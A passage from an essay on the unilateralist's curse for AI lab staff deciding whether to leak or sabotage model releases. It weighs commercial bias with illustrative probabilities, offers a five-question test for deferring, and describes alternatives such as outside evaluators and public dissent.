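Armstrong's argument supports caution by holders, but it also gives them a reason to distrust the lab's own review. He describes how scientists, when criticized for experiments that give flu viruses new abilities, relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments about the value of knowledge. Those methods suit ordinary research but were not designed to deal with a small chance of catastrophe. A company that judges its own model by its usual procedure may make the same mistake.

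### Commercial interests that the whole lab shares

Some OpenAI staff who took security concerns to top leaders and the board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals, according to NDTV. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source told NDTV that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August. But extra security can delay new models and complicate the company's plan to sell shares to the public. Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in avoiding those problems, so a vote among them cannot correct the resulting bias.

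The direction of the bias depends on the decision. Cancelling a launch costs the lab revenue, so it is better evidence of danger than keeping the weights private. For the same reason, a decision to launch is less trustworthy.

The table uses invented rates to show how much difference this can make. Half of the lab's models are dangerous. The lab cancels the launch of 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. It keeps the weights private for 99% of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones.

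| What the lab decides | Effect of commercial interest | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| To launch the model | Favours the decision | 30% |
| To cancel the launch | Opposes the decision | 92% |
| To keep the weights private | Favours the decision | 51% |

A holder who disagrees with a cancelled launch therefore has little reason to blame commercial bias, because the managers acted against their own financial interest. But managers might cancel a launch to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, or to keep a powerful model for their own research while rivals go without. If such motives led them to cancel 30% of safe launches, the 92% would fall to 67%. Heavy internal use of a model that the company calls too dangerous for customers would be a reason to suspect the last motive.

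Whichever way a group is biased, the remedy is a judgment from people who do not share its interest. A lone employee seldom qualifies, because they work for the same company and are also biased toward their own plan. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that might have morally important experiences, notes that people tend to overrate ideas they came up with themselves. The blind spot that helped someone think of a plan may also hide its flaws from them.

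### Sabotage, rival labs and irreversible delay

The curse also applies to an employee who thinks an approved launch is a mistake and can sabotage it, which is the spoiler case again. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) makes the same point about anyone with a veto. An engineer who fears a launch should therefore be as reluctant to sabotage it as a colleague should be to publish a withheld model.

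Labs face the same problem with one another as staff do within a lab. If five labs withhold similar models, and each independently has a 75% chance of recognising that publication would be harmful, the chance that at least one publishes is 76%. Before publishing, managers who expect their own staff to defer should ask why all their rivals are holding back.

Releasing a model is still more serious than delaying its release, because a lab can end a delay. Suppose a holder is 75% sure that release would be good, and that a good release is worth 1 and a bad one -1. Releasing the model now is worth 0.5 on average. A three-month review would be right 90% of the time, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. If the lab followed the review, waiting would be worth 0.58 on average, so even a fairly confident holder should prefer it. Immediate release would be better only if the delay reduced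 the benefit by more than about 22%.

If the possible harm were nine times the benefit, immediate release would be worth −1.5 and waiting would be worth 0.38. No loss from delay could then justify releasing the model now, because never releasing it would still be better.

Delay can't be undone when the benefit of acting expires. If a model could find flaws in hospital software that criminals will exploit next week, a review in three months comes too late. The digital minds essay describes a similar dilemma. Campaigners might get better policies by waiting until the science has advanced, but by then it could be too late to prevent widespread mistreatment of AI systems. The essay adds that being the first to act is itself evidence of acting too early, and that this evidence is stronger the further ahead of everyone else a person would be.

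Even a real emergency rarely requires releasing the model's weights publicly. In the hospital example, the lab could run the model itself and send the results to the people who maintain the software.

### A short test for when to defer

A holder can use five questions to decide whether to leave the decision to others:

1. Could several people take this step alone, and do they broadly want the same outcome?
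2. Would the step be hard to undo, and would other people suffer if it were a mistake?
3. Do the people who made the decision gain from it?
4. Would most of the benefit disappear before a fair review could finish?
5. Could a smaller or reversible step secure most of the benefit?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the holder should defer on that step. A yes to the third changes whom the holder should defer to, and is a reason to seek a review by people who have nothing to gain. There is a serious case against waiting only if the answer to the fourth is yes and the answer to the fifth is no. Even then, the possible benefit must outweigh the possible harm after the holder has discounted their own estimate.

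An engineer who thinks a pause is futile would answer yes to the first two questions and usually no to the fourth, so they should not publish the weights. An engineer who discovers that managers have hidden a failed safety test, and is deciding whether to report it to a regulator, would answer no to the second question and so has no duty to wait for colleagues to agree.

### What a dissenter can do short of release

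The easiest step is for a staff member to ask colleagues whether they have already considered the same argument and, if so, why they have not acted on it. They can then look for flaws in the argument together. The digital minds essay describes ten hypothetical organisations that each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful plan. The chance that none of them approves it is about 35%. If checks by their own staff and by outsiders cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%.

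The essay also recommends bargaining. An employee who wants the weights public and a manager who wants total secrecy might both accept early access for selected security researchers, with a fixed date for reconsidering wider release.

Staff could also take a concern to outside evaluators. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Hindustan Times. It has told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in categories such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. An approved route like this spares employees the risk that the three fired researchers allegedly took.

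Some people leave and argue in public. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three fired researchers published a letter answering the allegations against them, and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. People may lose their careers over such disputes, but others can judge the arguments without a copy of the model.

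Giving journalists sensitive technical details is riskier. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies to the media, since one outlet is enough to make a secret public. A dissenter can usually explain the disagreement without those details.

All these efforts may fail, and the lab may go on withholding a model that the public should have. But the dissenter can raise the matter again when a rival publishes a comparable model or new test results appear. Colleagues who opposed release no longer have that option once somebody has published the weights.
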